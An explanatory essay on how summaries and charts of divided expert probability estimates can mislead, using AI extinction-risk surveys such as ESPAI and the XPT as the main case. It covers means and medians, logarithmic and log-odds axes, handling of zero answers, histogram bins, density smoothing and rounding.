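# Charts of divided expert probability estimates: what each format shows and hides, with AI risk surveys as the main case

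## Why one number describes divided estimates badly

In expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists to estimate things that nobody can yet measure. For example, each specialist might give a probability between 0% and 100% that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction. Researchers often summarize the replies with an average. This works well enough when the estimates are close together, but when they fall into separate groups, the average can be a value that hardly anyone on the panel would defend.

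Estimates of the danger from AI differ about as much as probabilities can. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects some public examples of p(doom), the field's shorthand for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, Elon Musk around 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, gives no figure but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of the difference arises because "doom" means extinction to some people and loss of control over society to others.

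Scribner's article also contains a bar chart showing how likely a panel of experts considered various AI-related harms. It gives one figure for each harm, such as 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8% for false information. If those figures are means, the 21.5% bar would look the same whether every expert had answered 21.5% or a fifth of them had answered 100% and the rest just under 2%.

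### Twenty invented answers

A small example makes the trouble easier to see. Suppose that twenty experts estimate the probability of one catastrophe and give these answers, in percent:

0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 2, 20, 30, 40, 50, 50, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90

These numbers are invented. They combine several difficulties in a short list: a zero, some very small values, repeated round numbers and a gap in the middle.

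The median is the middle value when the answers are put in order. Twenty answers have two middle values, here 2% and 20%, and by convention the median is halfway between them, at 11%. The closest answers are nine percentage points away. The mean, the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, is about 27.3%. One expert gave an answer near that, 30%, but the mean still describes the panel poorly, because half of the experts said 2% or less and the other half averaged 54%.

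The median is also unstable in a panel like this. If a twenty-first expert joins and answers 1%, the median drops to 2%. If the newcomer answers 50%, it jumps to 20%. A third average, the geometric mean, is the twentieth root of the product of the twenty answers. It is zero here because a single answer of zero makes the product zero. Anyone summarizing this panel with one number therefore has to choose between a mean of 27.3%, a median of 11% and a geometric mean of 0%.

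Percentiles, histograms and density curves describe the shape of the answers. A percentile generalizes the median. The 75th percentile, 50% here, is the value with three quarters of the answers at or below it. A histogram divides the scale into intervals, called bins, and has a bar over each bin to show how many answers fall inside. A density curve replaces the bars with a smooth line, and the area under any stretch of the line represents the share of answers in that stretch.

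A mode is a value or region where answers are more common than on either side, so it appears as a peak. With bins ten points wide, the invented panel has a tall peak below 10%, with ten answers, and a low one starting at 50%, with three. A distribution with more than one mode is multimodal, and one with exactly two is bimodal. In a polarized distribution, the groups also lie far apart, with few answers between them. Answers that pile up at 10% and 20%, with a fair number at 15%, would be bimodal but not polarized. The invented panel is polarized, since nobody answered between 2% and 20%, although the upper group is spread over 70 points.

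Writers on AI risk do not always keep to that usage. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of AI and economic growth, describes two polarized camps of experts, one with a low p(doom) and one with a high one. It relies on *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), in which Field surveyed 111 AI experts and reported two viewpoints, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. But Field identified these viewpoints by asking experts to rate, on a five-point scale, their agreement with statements such as that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Experts who agreed with one reassuring statement tended to agree with the others, but this correlation does not show that their probability estimates cluster around two peaks. Experts spread evenly from relaxed to alarmed would produce the same kind of correlation.

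In real surveys, the mean and the median can differ widely. In 2023, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among researchers who publish at leading AI venues, asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 answers to one wording of the question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* explained the median as half of the respondents saying 5% or more, but it equally means that half said 5% or less.

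The gap between the two figures means that some high answers are pulling the mean upward, but it does not show how many there are or whether they form a group. Both figures would result if 70 of every 100 people answered 5% and the other 30 answered about 42%. They could also result from a single cluster of low answers that thins out gradually toward 100%.

### Spread between people and uncertainty within a person

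The mean and median can match even when experts are sharply divided. If five experts on a panel of ten answer 0% and the other five answer 100%, the mean and median are both 50%. They are also both 50% if all ten experts answer 50%, although the first panel is split between people who are certain of opposite outcomes and the second is in full agreement.

The first panel has the greatest possible spread between respondents (how far apart their estimates are). In the second, everyone gives the same estimate, but the uncertainty within each respondent (how unsure each person is) is as great as possible.

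For an event that either happens or does not, the two quantities add up exactly. Write p for one person's estimate as a fraction and m for the mean of all the estimates. The product p(1 − p) measures that person's uncertainty: it is 0 for someone who answers 0% or 100%, and it peaks at 0.25 for someone who answers 50%. Then

m(1 − m) = the average of p(1 − p) + the variance of p

where the variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from m. The left side is the uncertainty that a reader would infer from the mean alone. On the right, the first term is uncertainty within respondents and the second is spread between them. The first panel of ten gives 0.25 = 0 + 0.25, and the second gives 0.25 = 0.25 + 0. For the twenty invented experts the sum is 0.1984 = 0.1058 + 0.0926, so a little under half of the total is disagreement. A reader who knows only the figure 27.3% can work out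 the left side and has no means of splitting it.

Economists had the same problem with inflation forecasts. Several studies had used disagreement among forecasters as a measure of how uncertain they were. In *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (1992, reprinted from a 1987 article), Zarnowitz and Lambros objected that forecasters may agree or disagree, and in either case each may be confident or unsure. They also warned that an average may not represent a meaningful consensus when the forecasts are multimodal.

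Zarnowitz and Lambros tested whether the spread of forecasts reflects forecasters' uncertainty. They used a quarterly survey that asked respondents for a single forecast and for the percent chance that the result would fall in each of several intervals. The survey had gathered more than 4,600 such sets of probabilities for 1969 to 1981. The single forecasts were generally closer together than the width of the forecasters' own distributions would suggest, particularly at short horizons, so spread tended to understate uncertainty. The same may not hold for AI risk, where forecasters share much less data and some sound nearly certain.

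A person can also be unsure of the probability itself. Amodei gave a range of 10% to 25%, which is lost if a chart marks only the midpoint. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, at about 50%. Scribner's more recent article lists him at 10% to 20%, and in it he calls anyone's estimate of this kind a wild guess.

### The argument for showing the distribution

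In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker, Bates argues that the distribution of AI risk estimates matters at least as much as their center. Bates compares this to stocking trousers. Because some people have one leg or none, the average person has slightly fewer than two, but a shop that orders trousers with 1.97 legs will not sell any.

For the essay's main argument, Bates took a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith in which catastrophe requires six steps, and asked 42 people for the probability of each. The respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2%, and multiplying the average answers for the six steps gave 18.7%. Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the six, and repeat this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. The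 geometric mean of all the results was 1.6%.

The results cluster at the low end because one low answer makes the whole product small, and even an answer of 100% at another step can't raise it. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give a probability of about 1.3%.

Bates concludes that society can treat AI roughly as it treats natural pandemics if the risk is low, but that it may be worth giving up much of the economic benefit if the risk is high. A plan for a middling risk suits neither case, so Bates recommends preparing both strategies and spending more on finding out whether the risk is low or high.

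The essay makes a better case for drawing distributions in general than for its own distribution. The simulation combines one person's answer on the first step with another person's answer on the second, so its 5,000 results are not the opinions of the 42 people and may include combinations that nobody believes. Bates concedes that the method fails if the steps are correlated, and that only one model of the risk was available to use with it.

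Some respondents told Bates that their views were complicated, even bimodal, and that a single number could not express them. Bates also changed answers of 0% to 1% before the calculation. In the invented panel, this change would move the only 0% answer above five other experts' answers.

There is also an objection of principle. Someone deciding whether to accept a bet needs only one probability, the mean of the distribution of probabilities. Suppose that a coin toss selects one of two urns, and that 1% of the balls in one urn are black and 99% in the other. The chance of drawing a black ball is 50%, and a gambler who knows about the urns should bet exactly like one who knows only that figure. But the gambler who knows about the urns also knows that it would be useful to find out which one was selected, and that is much of what Bates wants funders to notice. A panel of experts also differs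 from a pair of urns, because the share of experts who say 90% is not the chance that 90% is right.

### The case for a single figure

The practical argument for one number is that people have to act on it. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2018) recalls the econometrician Jerry Hausman objecting at a conference that a client has no use for a range and needs a single number. Manski considers three possible reasons for such remarks: that people cannot cope with uncertainty, that one number simplifies a decision, and that an agreed number lets a group act together. He finds little evidence for the first and accepts the other two in limited settings. For example, dividing seats in the US House of Representatives among the states requires a single population figure for each state. In other settings, he argues, a person who acts as if one number were true will never hedge between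 options or pay for more information, which are often sensible responses to uncertainty.

In *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty*, Hullman (2019) surveyed 90 people who regularly make charts for others and asked why they had left uncertainty out. In 53 of the 85 answers, they said they did not want to confuse or overwhelm viewers, and in 15 they said they did not want to make the data seem questionable. Hullman also counted 449 published charts that invited readers to draw inferences, and only 14 of them showed uncertainty visually. The survey is good evidence of what chart makers fear, but it did not test whether viewers are in fact overwhelmed.

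The remaining argument for a single number is that readers will remember only one whatever the chart contains, so the chart's author had better choose it for them. News coverage gives this some support. In September 2026, CBS News put one researcher's estimate in a headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). The essay *In partial defence of p(doom)* makes the related argument that the number is not very useful between people who already know the arguments, but most of the public has no idea how worried anyone in the field is, and an honest figure conveys that quickly.

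The claim about memory is plausible, but a headline is evidence of what editors choose, not of what readers remember. A short summary also doesn't have to be an average. "Half said 2% or less and half said 20% or more" takes barely longer to read than "the median was 11%", and it describes the twenty experts far better.

A report can print a single number beside a chart. Adding a range around the number, as a box plot or confidence interval does, is not enough, because the range can span a gap where there are no answers. The useful test of any format is to draw the twenty answers in it and check whether readers can see the separate groups, tell how many people are in each, and distinguish very small answers, such as 0.001%, from 1%.

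## The probability axis: percentages, logarithms and log-odds

In a chart of probability estimates, 0.001% and 1% almost touch on a linear percentage axis but can be more than half a page apart on a logarithmic one. The choice of axis affects which group of experts looks united, and it can change how many groups a reader sees.

### Four ways to space probabilities

On a percent axis, equal distances stand for equal differences in probability, so the step from 1% to 2% is as long as the step from 50% to 51%. If an axis from 0% to 100% is 100 millimeters long, 1% is one millimeter from the left end and 0.01% is a hundredth of a millimeter from the left end, less than the width of a printed line.

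On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 0.1% to 1% is as long as the step from 1% to 10%. The axis has to begin above zero. If it is 100 millimeters long and runs from 0.001% to 100%, each of its five factors of ten takes up 20 millimeters. Small probabilities get plenty of room, but everything from 50% to 100% has to fit into the last six millimeters.

A log-odds axis is symmetric around 50%, so 1% and 99% are the same distance from the middle. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1 − p), so the odds are 1 at a probability of 50% and 99 at 99%. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 at 50%, about −4.6 at 1% and about +4.6 at 99%.

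A pseudo-log axis is roughly linear near zero and logarithmic further out. One common formula places a probability p at asinh(p/c), where asinh is the inverse hyperbolic sine and c is a constant the chart's designer picks. The result is close to p/c when p is much smaller than c, and close to ln(2p/c) when p is much larger.

The table gives distances in millimeters from the left end of a 100-millimeter axis. The logarithmic axis runs from 0.001% to 100%, the log-odds axis from 0.001% to 99.999%, and the pseudo-log axis from 0% to 100% with c set to 0.1%.

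| Probability | Percent | Logarithmic | Log-odds | Pseudo-log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | no place | no place | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 20 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 1 | 60 | 30 | 39.4 |
| 50% | 50 | 94 | 50 | 90.9 |
| 99% | 99 | 99.9 | 70 | 99.9 |

Except on the percent axis, these positions depend on the designer's settings. For example, setting c to 0.001% instead of 0.1% would put 0.01% about 25 millimeters from the left end of the pseudo-log axis.

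### The twenty answers on two axes

On the percent axis, the ten low answers in the invented panel, from 0% to 2%, fit into two millimeters, while the ten high answers, from 20% to 90%, spread over 70 millimeters. A reader would conclude that the low group agrees almost perfectly and the high group disagrees widely.

The logarithmic axis reverses this, with the nine low answers above zero taking up 66 millimeters and the ten high answers 13. Both pictures are accurate. Two experts who answer 0.001% and 1% are less than one percentage point apart, but the second thinks the catastrophe is a thousand times as likely as the first does. Answers of 20% and 90% are 70 points apart but differ by a factor of only 4.5.

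The empty stretch between 2% and 20% is about as long on both axes, 18 millimeters on the percent axis and 20 on the logarithmic one. It is the longest gap on the percent axis, but two others match it on the logarithmic axis. Nobody on the panel answered between 0.001% and 0.01%, or between 0.01% and 0.1%, and each of those gaps also spans a factor of ten. On the logarithmic axis, the answers therefore look less like two camps than like a cluster at the high end with a long tail of lower estimates.

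The change is even clearer in a histogram. On the percent axis, the tallest bar was at the left end. On the logarithmic axis, with one bin for each factor of ten, the bars hold 1, 1, 3, 4 and 10 answers from left to right, leaving out the zero, so the only peak is at the right end. The wide bins hide the gap, but the tallest bar moves because of the change of axis.

The order of the answers and the number of people between any two values are the same on every axis, so "Nobody answered between 2% and 20%" is true on all of them if it is true on one. The number of peaks can change with the axis. The median also changes here because it is halfway between 2% and 20%, which is 11% on a percent axis but about 6.3% on a logarithmic one.

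### How an axis creates a peak

A density curve represents people by area. If a new axis stretches some part of the scale, the same people occupy a wider strip, so the curve over that strip has to drop. If the axis squeezes the strip, the curve has to rise. Suppose that y = g(x) converts positions on an old axis to positions on a new one, and that g always increases. Then

density at x on the old axis = density at y on the new axis × g′(x)

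where g′(x), the derivative of g, measures how much the new axis stretches the scale at that point. For a change from percentages to log-odds, with p written as a fraction, g′(p) is 1/(p(1 − p)). This is 4 at 50%, about 101 at 1% and about 10,000 at 0.01%. To turn a curve on the log-odds axis back into one on the percent axis, one multiplies its height by those numbers, which can raise the ends enormously.

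If a large panel's answers are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, their density curve is flat on the percent axis. On the log-odds axis, the height of the curve at probability p is p(1 − p), which has one peak, at 50%. On the logarithmic axis, the height is proportional to p, so the curve rises all the way to 100%.

Now suppose that the log-odds follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and variance σ². Write x for the log-odds. By the rule above, the height of the curve on the percent axis is proportional to

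exp(−x²/(2σ²)) × 1/(p(1 − p))

The peaks and valleys are where the slope is zero. Taking the logarithm of this expression and differentiating with respect to x gives the condition

tanh(x/2) = x/σ²

The left side is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and has a slope of 1/2 at its center. The right side is a straight line with a slope of 1/σ². The two always meet at x = 0, which corresponds to a probability of 50%.

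If σ² is 2 or less, the line is at least as steep as the S-curve at the center and they meet only there, so the distribution has one peak on the percent axis, at 50%. If σ² is more than 2, the line is shallower than the S-curve at the center and also crosses it once on each side. The distribution then peaks at those two crossings, with a low point between them at 50%.

With a variance of 2, which is not extreme, about 68% of the panel's answers are between 20% and 80%. With a variance of 4, the curve on the percentage axis has peaks at about 2% and 98%, almost twice as high as the valley between them. On the log-odds axis, the curve has a single peak whatever the variance.

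### A poll with two peaks or one

This result bears on how the LessWrong post *Various AI doom pathways (and how likely they are)* interprets a real survey about AI extinction. The post calls the survey's results strongly bimodal. It argues that answers would follow a normal distribution if people disagreed only about details, so the two peaks suggest that people use fundamentally different methods to estimate the risk.

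A commenter replied that the poll does not show two peaks. It had four ranges of answers, and the supposed peaks were the ranges at the two ends. On a log-odds axis the end ranges extend to infinity, while the middle two are bounded, so a wide enough normal curve has much of its area in the end ranges. The commenter thought the results were quite consistent with a single normal curve for the log-odds, with a mean of −2.5, or about 8%, and a standard deviation of 5.

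The variance of that curve is 25, far above 2. Because the mean is not zero, the condition for peaks and valleys becomes tanh(x/2) = (x + 2.5)/25, which has three solutions. On the percent axis, the curve has a valley at about 55%, one peak at about one in 900 billion and another about one in six billion below 100%. On any printed chart, those peaks would appear at 0% and 100%. Under this curve, about 34% of people answer below 1% and about 17% answer above 90%.

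The commenter is right that tall bars at both ends are poor evidence of two kinds of people. The fit also weakens the post's inference about methods, because people who share a method could produce the poll's shape. Suppose that each person weighs many considerations and that each one multiplies the person's odds by some factor. Disagreements about the factors then add up on the log-odds axis, and a sum of many independent differences tends toward a normal curve. Twenty-five independent disagreements, each with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, would together give a standard deviation of 5.

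The poll is easy to fit, though, because its four percentages must add up to 100% and so contain only three independent numbers. The commenter could adjust two parameters, the mean and the standard deviation, which leaves only one number to test the curve. Two separate groups of respondents might have fitted just as well, and the commenter also saw weak signs of extra answers between 0% and 1%. Deciding between one group and two would require the individual estimates. Whatever the number of peaks, a standard deviation of 5 is a very large disagreement, because two people that far apart would give odds that differ by a factor of about 148.

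### Evidence and decisions

The commenter called log-odds a natural measure of probability, and there is a good argument for that. Suppose someone learns a fact that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, this doubles the person's odds. Doubling the odds moves 1% to about 2%, 50% to 67% and 99% to 99.5%, and all three moves have the same length on a log-odds axis. Distance on that axis therefore measures evidence. An expert who says 0.001% would need about five times as much evidence to reach 1% as an expert who says 20% would need to reach 50%.

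One argument for the percent axis is that people act on probabilities, not log-odds. The expected loss from a catastrophe is its probability multiplied by its size. If eight billion lives are at stake, lowering the risk from 50% to 40% saves 800 million lives in expectation, and lowering it from 0.1% to 0.001% saves about eight million. On the logarithmic axis in the table, the first change covers two millimeters and the second covers 40. On a percent axis, the distance is proportional to the expected number of lives saved. The percent axis also makes clear that 1% and 99% call for very different policies, even though both are equally far from 50% in log-odds.

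The curve fitted to the poll is centered on 8%, but the mean of the probabilities it describes is about 32%. Someone who took the top of the bell as the panel's view and used it to calculate an expected loss would get a quarter of the figure the mean gives.

The reply is right about the size of the stakes, but many decisions depend on a threshold. If a safety rule allowed a risk of at most one in 100,000, decision-makers would need to know which experts put the risk above that line, and nobody could read this from a percent axis. The reply also has little bearing on whether a panel of experts contains two groups. "Bimodal" has no definite meaning until the writer names the axis. A chart for decision-makers should include the percent axis, even if a second plot beside it magnifies the small answers.

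### Extinction estimates in the XPT

The best-known AI risk data with very small probability estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts on several risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants could debate one another and had incentives to share their best arguments. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. The experts remained more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run.

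The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 2% in a sample of the general public. The public's answers about extinction, however, depended heavily on the wording of the question.

The institute's chart shows the groups side by side on a nonlinear scale, with roughly half of the superforecasters in a clump near 0% that looks like a consensus. A later reanalysis used the institute's public data to draw histograms of the base-ten logarithms of the individual answers, and on that scale the clumped answers were spread out. Leaving out zeros, the highest answer among the 88 superforecasters was about 100 billion times the lowest. The 29 AI experts' answers were less spread out. Two were far below the rest, and the others were scattered fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty.

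The real data show the same pattern as the invented panel, which corrects the impression that the skeptics all think alike. But the figure of 100 billion depends on only two estimates, the highest and the lowest, and would be smaller if one very skeptical superforecaster had typed fewer zeros after the decimal point. An axis that covers eleven factors of ten and ends at 100% also leaves less than a fifth of its length for probabilities above 1%.

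No one can check what most of that length represents, either. If a forecaster often says 75%, one can count how many of the predicted events happen, but checking forecasts of one in a million the same way would take millions of them. The superforecasters' record is little evidence of whether they can tell one in a billion from one in a trillion, yet a logarithmic axis gives that difference as much room as the difference between 0.1% and 100%.

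The choice of axis also affects how the gap between superforecasters and AI experts seems to change with the time horizon. For extinction by 2030, the median was 0.0001% among superforecasters and 0.02% among experts. For 2050, the medians were 0.03% and 1.1%. The experts' median was 200 times as high for 2030, about 37 times as high for 2050 and about eight times as high for 2100, so the two groups draw closer on a logarithmic axis as the horizon lengthens. On a percent axis they move apart, with a gap of 0.02 percentage points for 2030, 1.07 for 2050 and 2.62 for 2100. Whether the groups disagree most about the near or the far future therefore depends on whether disagreement is measured in ratios or in percentage points.

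### What to do with zero

A logarithmic axis cannot show zero. Each factor of ten takes up the same length, and dividing 1% by ten repeatedly never gives 0%, so zero would be infinitely far to the left. But seven of the XPT's experts and superforecasters answered 0% to the question about extinction by 2100. Some may have thought extinction by then was impossible, and others may have rounded a tiny number down.

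Chart makers can leave out answers of 0%, but that removes the most skeptical people and makes the panel look more worried and less divided. Only one of the 20 experts in the invented panel says 0%, yet leaving out that answer raises the median from 11% to 20%.

Chart makers can also replace zeros with a small positive value, called a floor. The XPT reanalysis plotted zeros at one in a quadrillion, but cautioned that the people who gave them might have given a much higher or lower number if pressed. A floor keeps everyone on the chart, and if it is below all the other answers, it also preserves the order of the answers. Bates's change of 0% to 1% was also a floor, but it was too high to preserve the order.

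The arbitrary floor then affects the rest of the chart. An axis that goes down to one in a quadrillion covers 15 factors of ten, and answers from 1% to 100% share 13% of its length. With a floor of one in a million, they would share a third of it. Averages of logarithms are just as sensitive to the floor. The geometric mean of the invented panel is 0.7% with a floor of one in a quadrillion, 2.0% with a floor of one in a million and 3.3% with the zero left out. The chart also shows people who answered 0% as a distant cluster who all gave the same tiny probability, though none of them did.

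A logarithmic axis has no position for zero, so the designer can stack the zeros in a separate column labeled "0%" to the left of the axis, with a visible break between them. Readers can then count the zeros, and the break shows that the distance across it does not represent a ratio. A smooth density curve cannot cross the break, so the area under it should represent only the people who gave positive answers, with the share of zeros written beside the column. A log-odds axis needs another column at the right end for anyone who answers 100%.

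A pseudo-log axis includes zero without a break, but c determines how far a tiny answer appears from zero. With c at 0.1%, as in the table, an answer of 0.001% is 0.13 millimeters from zero, and the two marks would overlap in print. With c at 0.001%, they would be about seven millimeters apart. For a survey where some people answer "impossible" and others "one in 100,000", the separate column is the better choice because it keeps the two answers apart without giving anyone an invented estimate.

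### How people read logarithmic axes

Even scientists often misread logarithmic axes, which makes these axes less useful even when they suit the data. In *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018) surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America and received 988 responses, 623 of them complete. The graphs they showed had either two linear axes or two logarithmic ones, chosen at random. By the study's overall measure, 93% of respondents interpreted the linear graphs correctly and 56% the logarithmic ones. On one item the figures were 86% and 9%.

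*Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!*, Menge's account of how the study came about, describes two curves showing how rabbit and chipmunk populations changed with distance. On linear axes, most people saw that one population changed more steeply at short distances and the other at longer ones. On logarithmic axes, most people thought the rabbit population changed less steeply at every distance. The ecologists' confidence with logarithms was unrelated to how well they understood them. A referee who helped get an earlier version of the paper rejected had misread distances of 1 to 100 meters on its axes as 10 to 10¹⁰⁰ meters.

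Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed about 2,000 US residents the growth in COVID-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. They asked in which of two periods, each about a week long, deaths had increased more. Their summary for the London School of Economics, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, reports that 84% of people with the linear graph answered correctly, compared with 41% of those with the logarithmic graph. Picking a period at random would have done better than 41%, so the logarithmic graph misled people. Its curve was flattening while deaths were still rising faster, and many people seem to have read the flattening as a slowdown.

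People who saw the logarithmic graph also made worse forecasts. On average, they predicted 71,250 deaths a week later, while the linear group predicted 63,429. The actual number was 54,256. Both groups were about equally confident in their answers.

One reader of the summary objected that the questions favored linear graphs, because they tested how well people could judge change over a single week. The logarithmic graph also had no labels between 10,000 and 100,000. Romano and colleagues accepted that people might do better with logarithms if the questions or the graph were different.

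*Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments* (Ryan and Evers, 2021) provides weaker evidence than its title suggests. In one experiment, 266 online workers predicted COVID-19 case totals in four countries for up to ten days ahead. In another, 403 workers did the same for an imaginary country. According to the published analysis, a logarithmic axis increased the average error in both experiments, by about 14,000 cases for the real countries and about 900 for the imaginary one. But the tests Ryan and Evers had registered in advance found no significant effect in either experiment.

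They argue that the planned tests left in obvious outliers and made poor use of each person's several predictions. The criticism is fair, but changing an analysis after seeing the data makes a false positive more likely. Exploratory results from the imaginary country also suggest that people with better number skills made smaller errors.

Other experiments found that logarithmic axes can help. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, people predicted steep growth more easily when a logarithmic scale turned the curve into a straight line. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people with linear graphs described the data correctly about 90% of the time, but around 40% of them went wrong when comparing curves and predicting which would grow faster. The logarithmic scale made description harder but helped with prediction. A Canadian study, *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations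 of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support for Confinement*, found no effect of the scale on what people wanted the government to do.

All of these experiments concern curves, mostly of growth over time. Readers of a chart of expert estimates don't have to judge growth rates, only find the value of a mark and compare one cluster with another. Some of the errors would still carry over. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people read the small tick marks on a logarithmic axis as if they were evenly spaced in value. On a chart of AI risk, a person who made that mistake would read a mark halfway along the axis between 10% and 100% as 55%, when it stands for about 32%.

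Labels can prevent part of this. *Logarithmic scales*, from Calling Bullshit, a site about misleading uses of data, advises against labeling an axis with the logarithms themselves, since anyone who overlooks the word "log" completely misreads the scale. Marks at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% are safer than marks from −2 to 2, and extra labels at 3% and 30% would show where the halfway points are.

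Romano and colleagues recommend linear graphs for the public, or at least both scales together. They considered testing the two graphs together but decided to keep their groups larger, so their experiment does not show whether a second graph helps. For answers that range from 0.001% to 90%, a linear graph alone would hide most of the disagreement among the skeptics, so showing both graphs is the better choice even without a test.

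## Bins, smoothing and the answers respondents were offered

The bin width of a histogram or the smoothing of a density curve can make the gap between two groups appear or disappear on either axis. The survey question can also hide differences, because no chart can separate two experts with different estimates who had to choose the same answer.

### Bins

The designer of a histogram has to decide how wide the bins are, where the first one starts, and where to put an answer that falls exactly on an edge. The table shows how these decisions change a histogram of the 19 invented answers above zero on a logarithmic axis.

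| Bins | Answers per bin, from left to right | Peaks |
|---|---|---|
| One factor of ten wide, edge answers go up | 1, 1, 3, 4, 10 | 1 |
| Same bins, edge answers go down | 2, 2, 4, 1, 10 | 2 |
| Same width, shifted by half a bin | 1, 1, 2, 5, 2, 8 | 2 |
| First row with the top two bins split | 1, 1, 3, 4, 0, 2, 8 | 2 |
| First row with every bin split | 1, 0, 1, 0, 2, 1, 4, 0, 2, 8 | 5 |

The first row looks like a single peak with a tail. Splitting its top two bins at their midpoints on the logarithmic axis, about 3.2% and 32%, changes their counts from 4 and 10 to 4, 0, 2 and 8, which reveals the gap between 2% and 20%. But splitting only those two bins is selective. Splitting every bin produces three empty ones, two of which only separate one or two very skeptical experts from the next expert.

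The second row has the same bins as the first, but the three experts who said exactly 1% are now one bin lower, which creates a second peak. By default, the statistics program R puts an answer on an edge into the lower bin, and the Python library NumPy puts it into the upper one, so two analysts could get different charts from the same data and bins. It is safer to put the edges at values that few people choose, such as the 0.32%, 3.2% and 32% used in the third row.

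When bins differ in width, the area of each bar, not its height, should represent the number of answers. In the fourth row, the split bins are half as wide as the others, so each answer in them has to add twice as much height.

Bin width causes the same difficulties on the percent axis. Bins ten points wide show the gap, but three equal bins hold 12, 5 and 3 answers, which looks like a smooth decline. With bins five points wide, every second bin from 20% upward is empty because all the high answers are multiples of ten. For a panel this small, a designer should try several widths and distrust any group that appears in only one of them.

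### Density curves and violin plots

A kernel density curve does away with bin edges. The designer replaces each answer with a small bump, usually a bell curve, and adds up the bumps. For n answers x₁ to xₙ, the height of the curve at x is

f(x) = (1/(nh)) × the sum over all answers of K((x − xᵢ)/h)

where K is the shape of the bump and h, the bandwidth, is its width. A large bandwidth blurs neighboring answers together, as wide bins do.

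With a bandwidth of 3 percentage points, the curve for the invented panel has nine peaks on the percent axis, one for the skeptics and one for each multiple of ten from 20% to 90%. With a bandwidth of 10 points, it has two peaks, near 0% and 50%. With a bandwidth of 18 points, it has one peak at the low end and slopes down through the upper group.

A common rule of thumb also gives a bandwidth of eighteen points for this panel. The rule multiplies the standard deviation by 1.06 and divides by the fifth root of the sample size. It is designed for data with a single bell curve. When there are two groups, the distance between them inflates the standard deviation, so the rule smooths too heavily and can hide the division.

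Too little smoothing creates false peaks, especially in small samples. In a sample of twenty experts, each contributes 5% of the area under the curve, so three who happen to give similar answers can produce a visible bump. A reader who sees only the curve can't tell how many people a bump represents.

The curve can also extend below 0% or above 100%. A bump centered on 0% has half its area below 0%. With a bandwidth of 10 points, about 24% of the area for the invented panel lies below 0% and about 1% lies above 100%. Cutting the curve off at 0% removes the negative values but leaves the curve about half as high as it should be near 0%, where the skeptics are. Folding the area outside the range back over the edge is better. A third option is to smooth the answers on a log-odds axis and convert the curve back to percentages, but this can't handle answers of 0%, and the conversion can add peaks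 because of the change-of-variables rule described earlier.

A violin plot is a density curve mirrored across a center line, so it is widest where answers are most common. Several violins fit side by side, which makes them convenient for comparing groups of experts. They have all the problems of density curves, and software often gives every violin the same area or maximum width, so a group of ten can look as large as a group of a thousand. Many programs also trim the violin at the lowest and highest answers, which hides any part of the curve that smoothing extended below 0% without correcting for it. A violin plot should at least show the number of respondents in each group and a mark for each answer.

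### Round numbers

People tend to answer in round numbers, and the resulting heaps can look like groups. In *The visual analog rating scale of health-related quality of life*, 89% of the health ratings ended in 0 and another 9% in 5. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, found strong evidence of rounding in the percent chances people gave for future events in the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans.

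*Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2022) found that about half of the respondents in that survey gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale, and about 5% did the opposite. Respondents also chose 25 and 75 more often than other numbers ending in 5. A chart of such answers will therefore tend to have a few tall spikes in the middle and a finer scatter at the ends, even if the underlying beliefs vary smoothly.

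The spike at 50% needs careful reading because some people seem to use that answer to mean that they don't know. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, noticed an implausible "blip" at 50 in answers to survey questions about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. In their two studies, the blip appeared when people could write any number and vanished when they chose from a scale with explicit options. They concluded that the open question leads some people to write 50% to mean "fifty-fifty", as a way of saying they have no idea.

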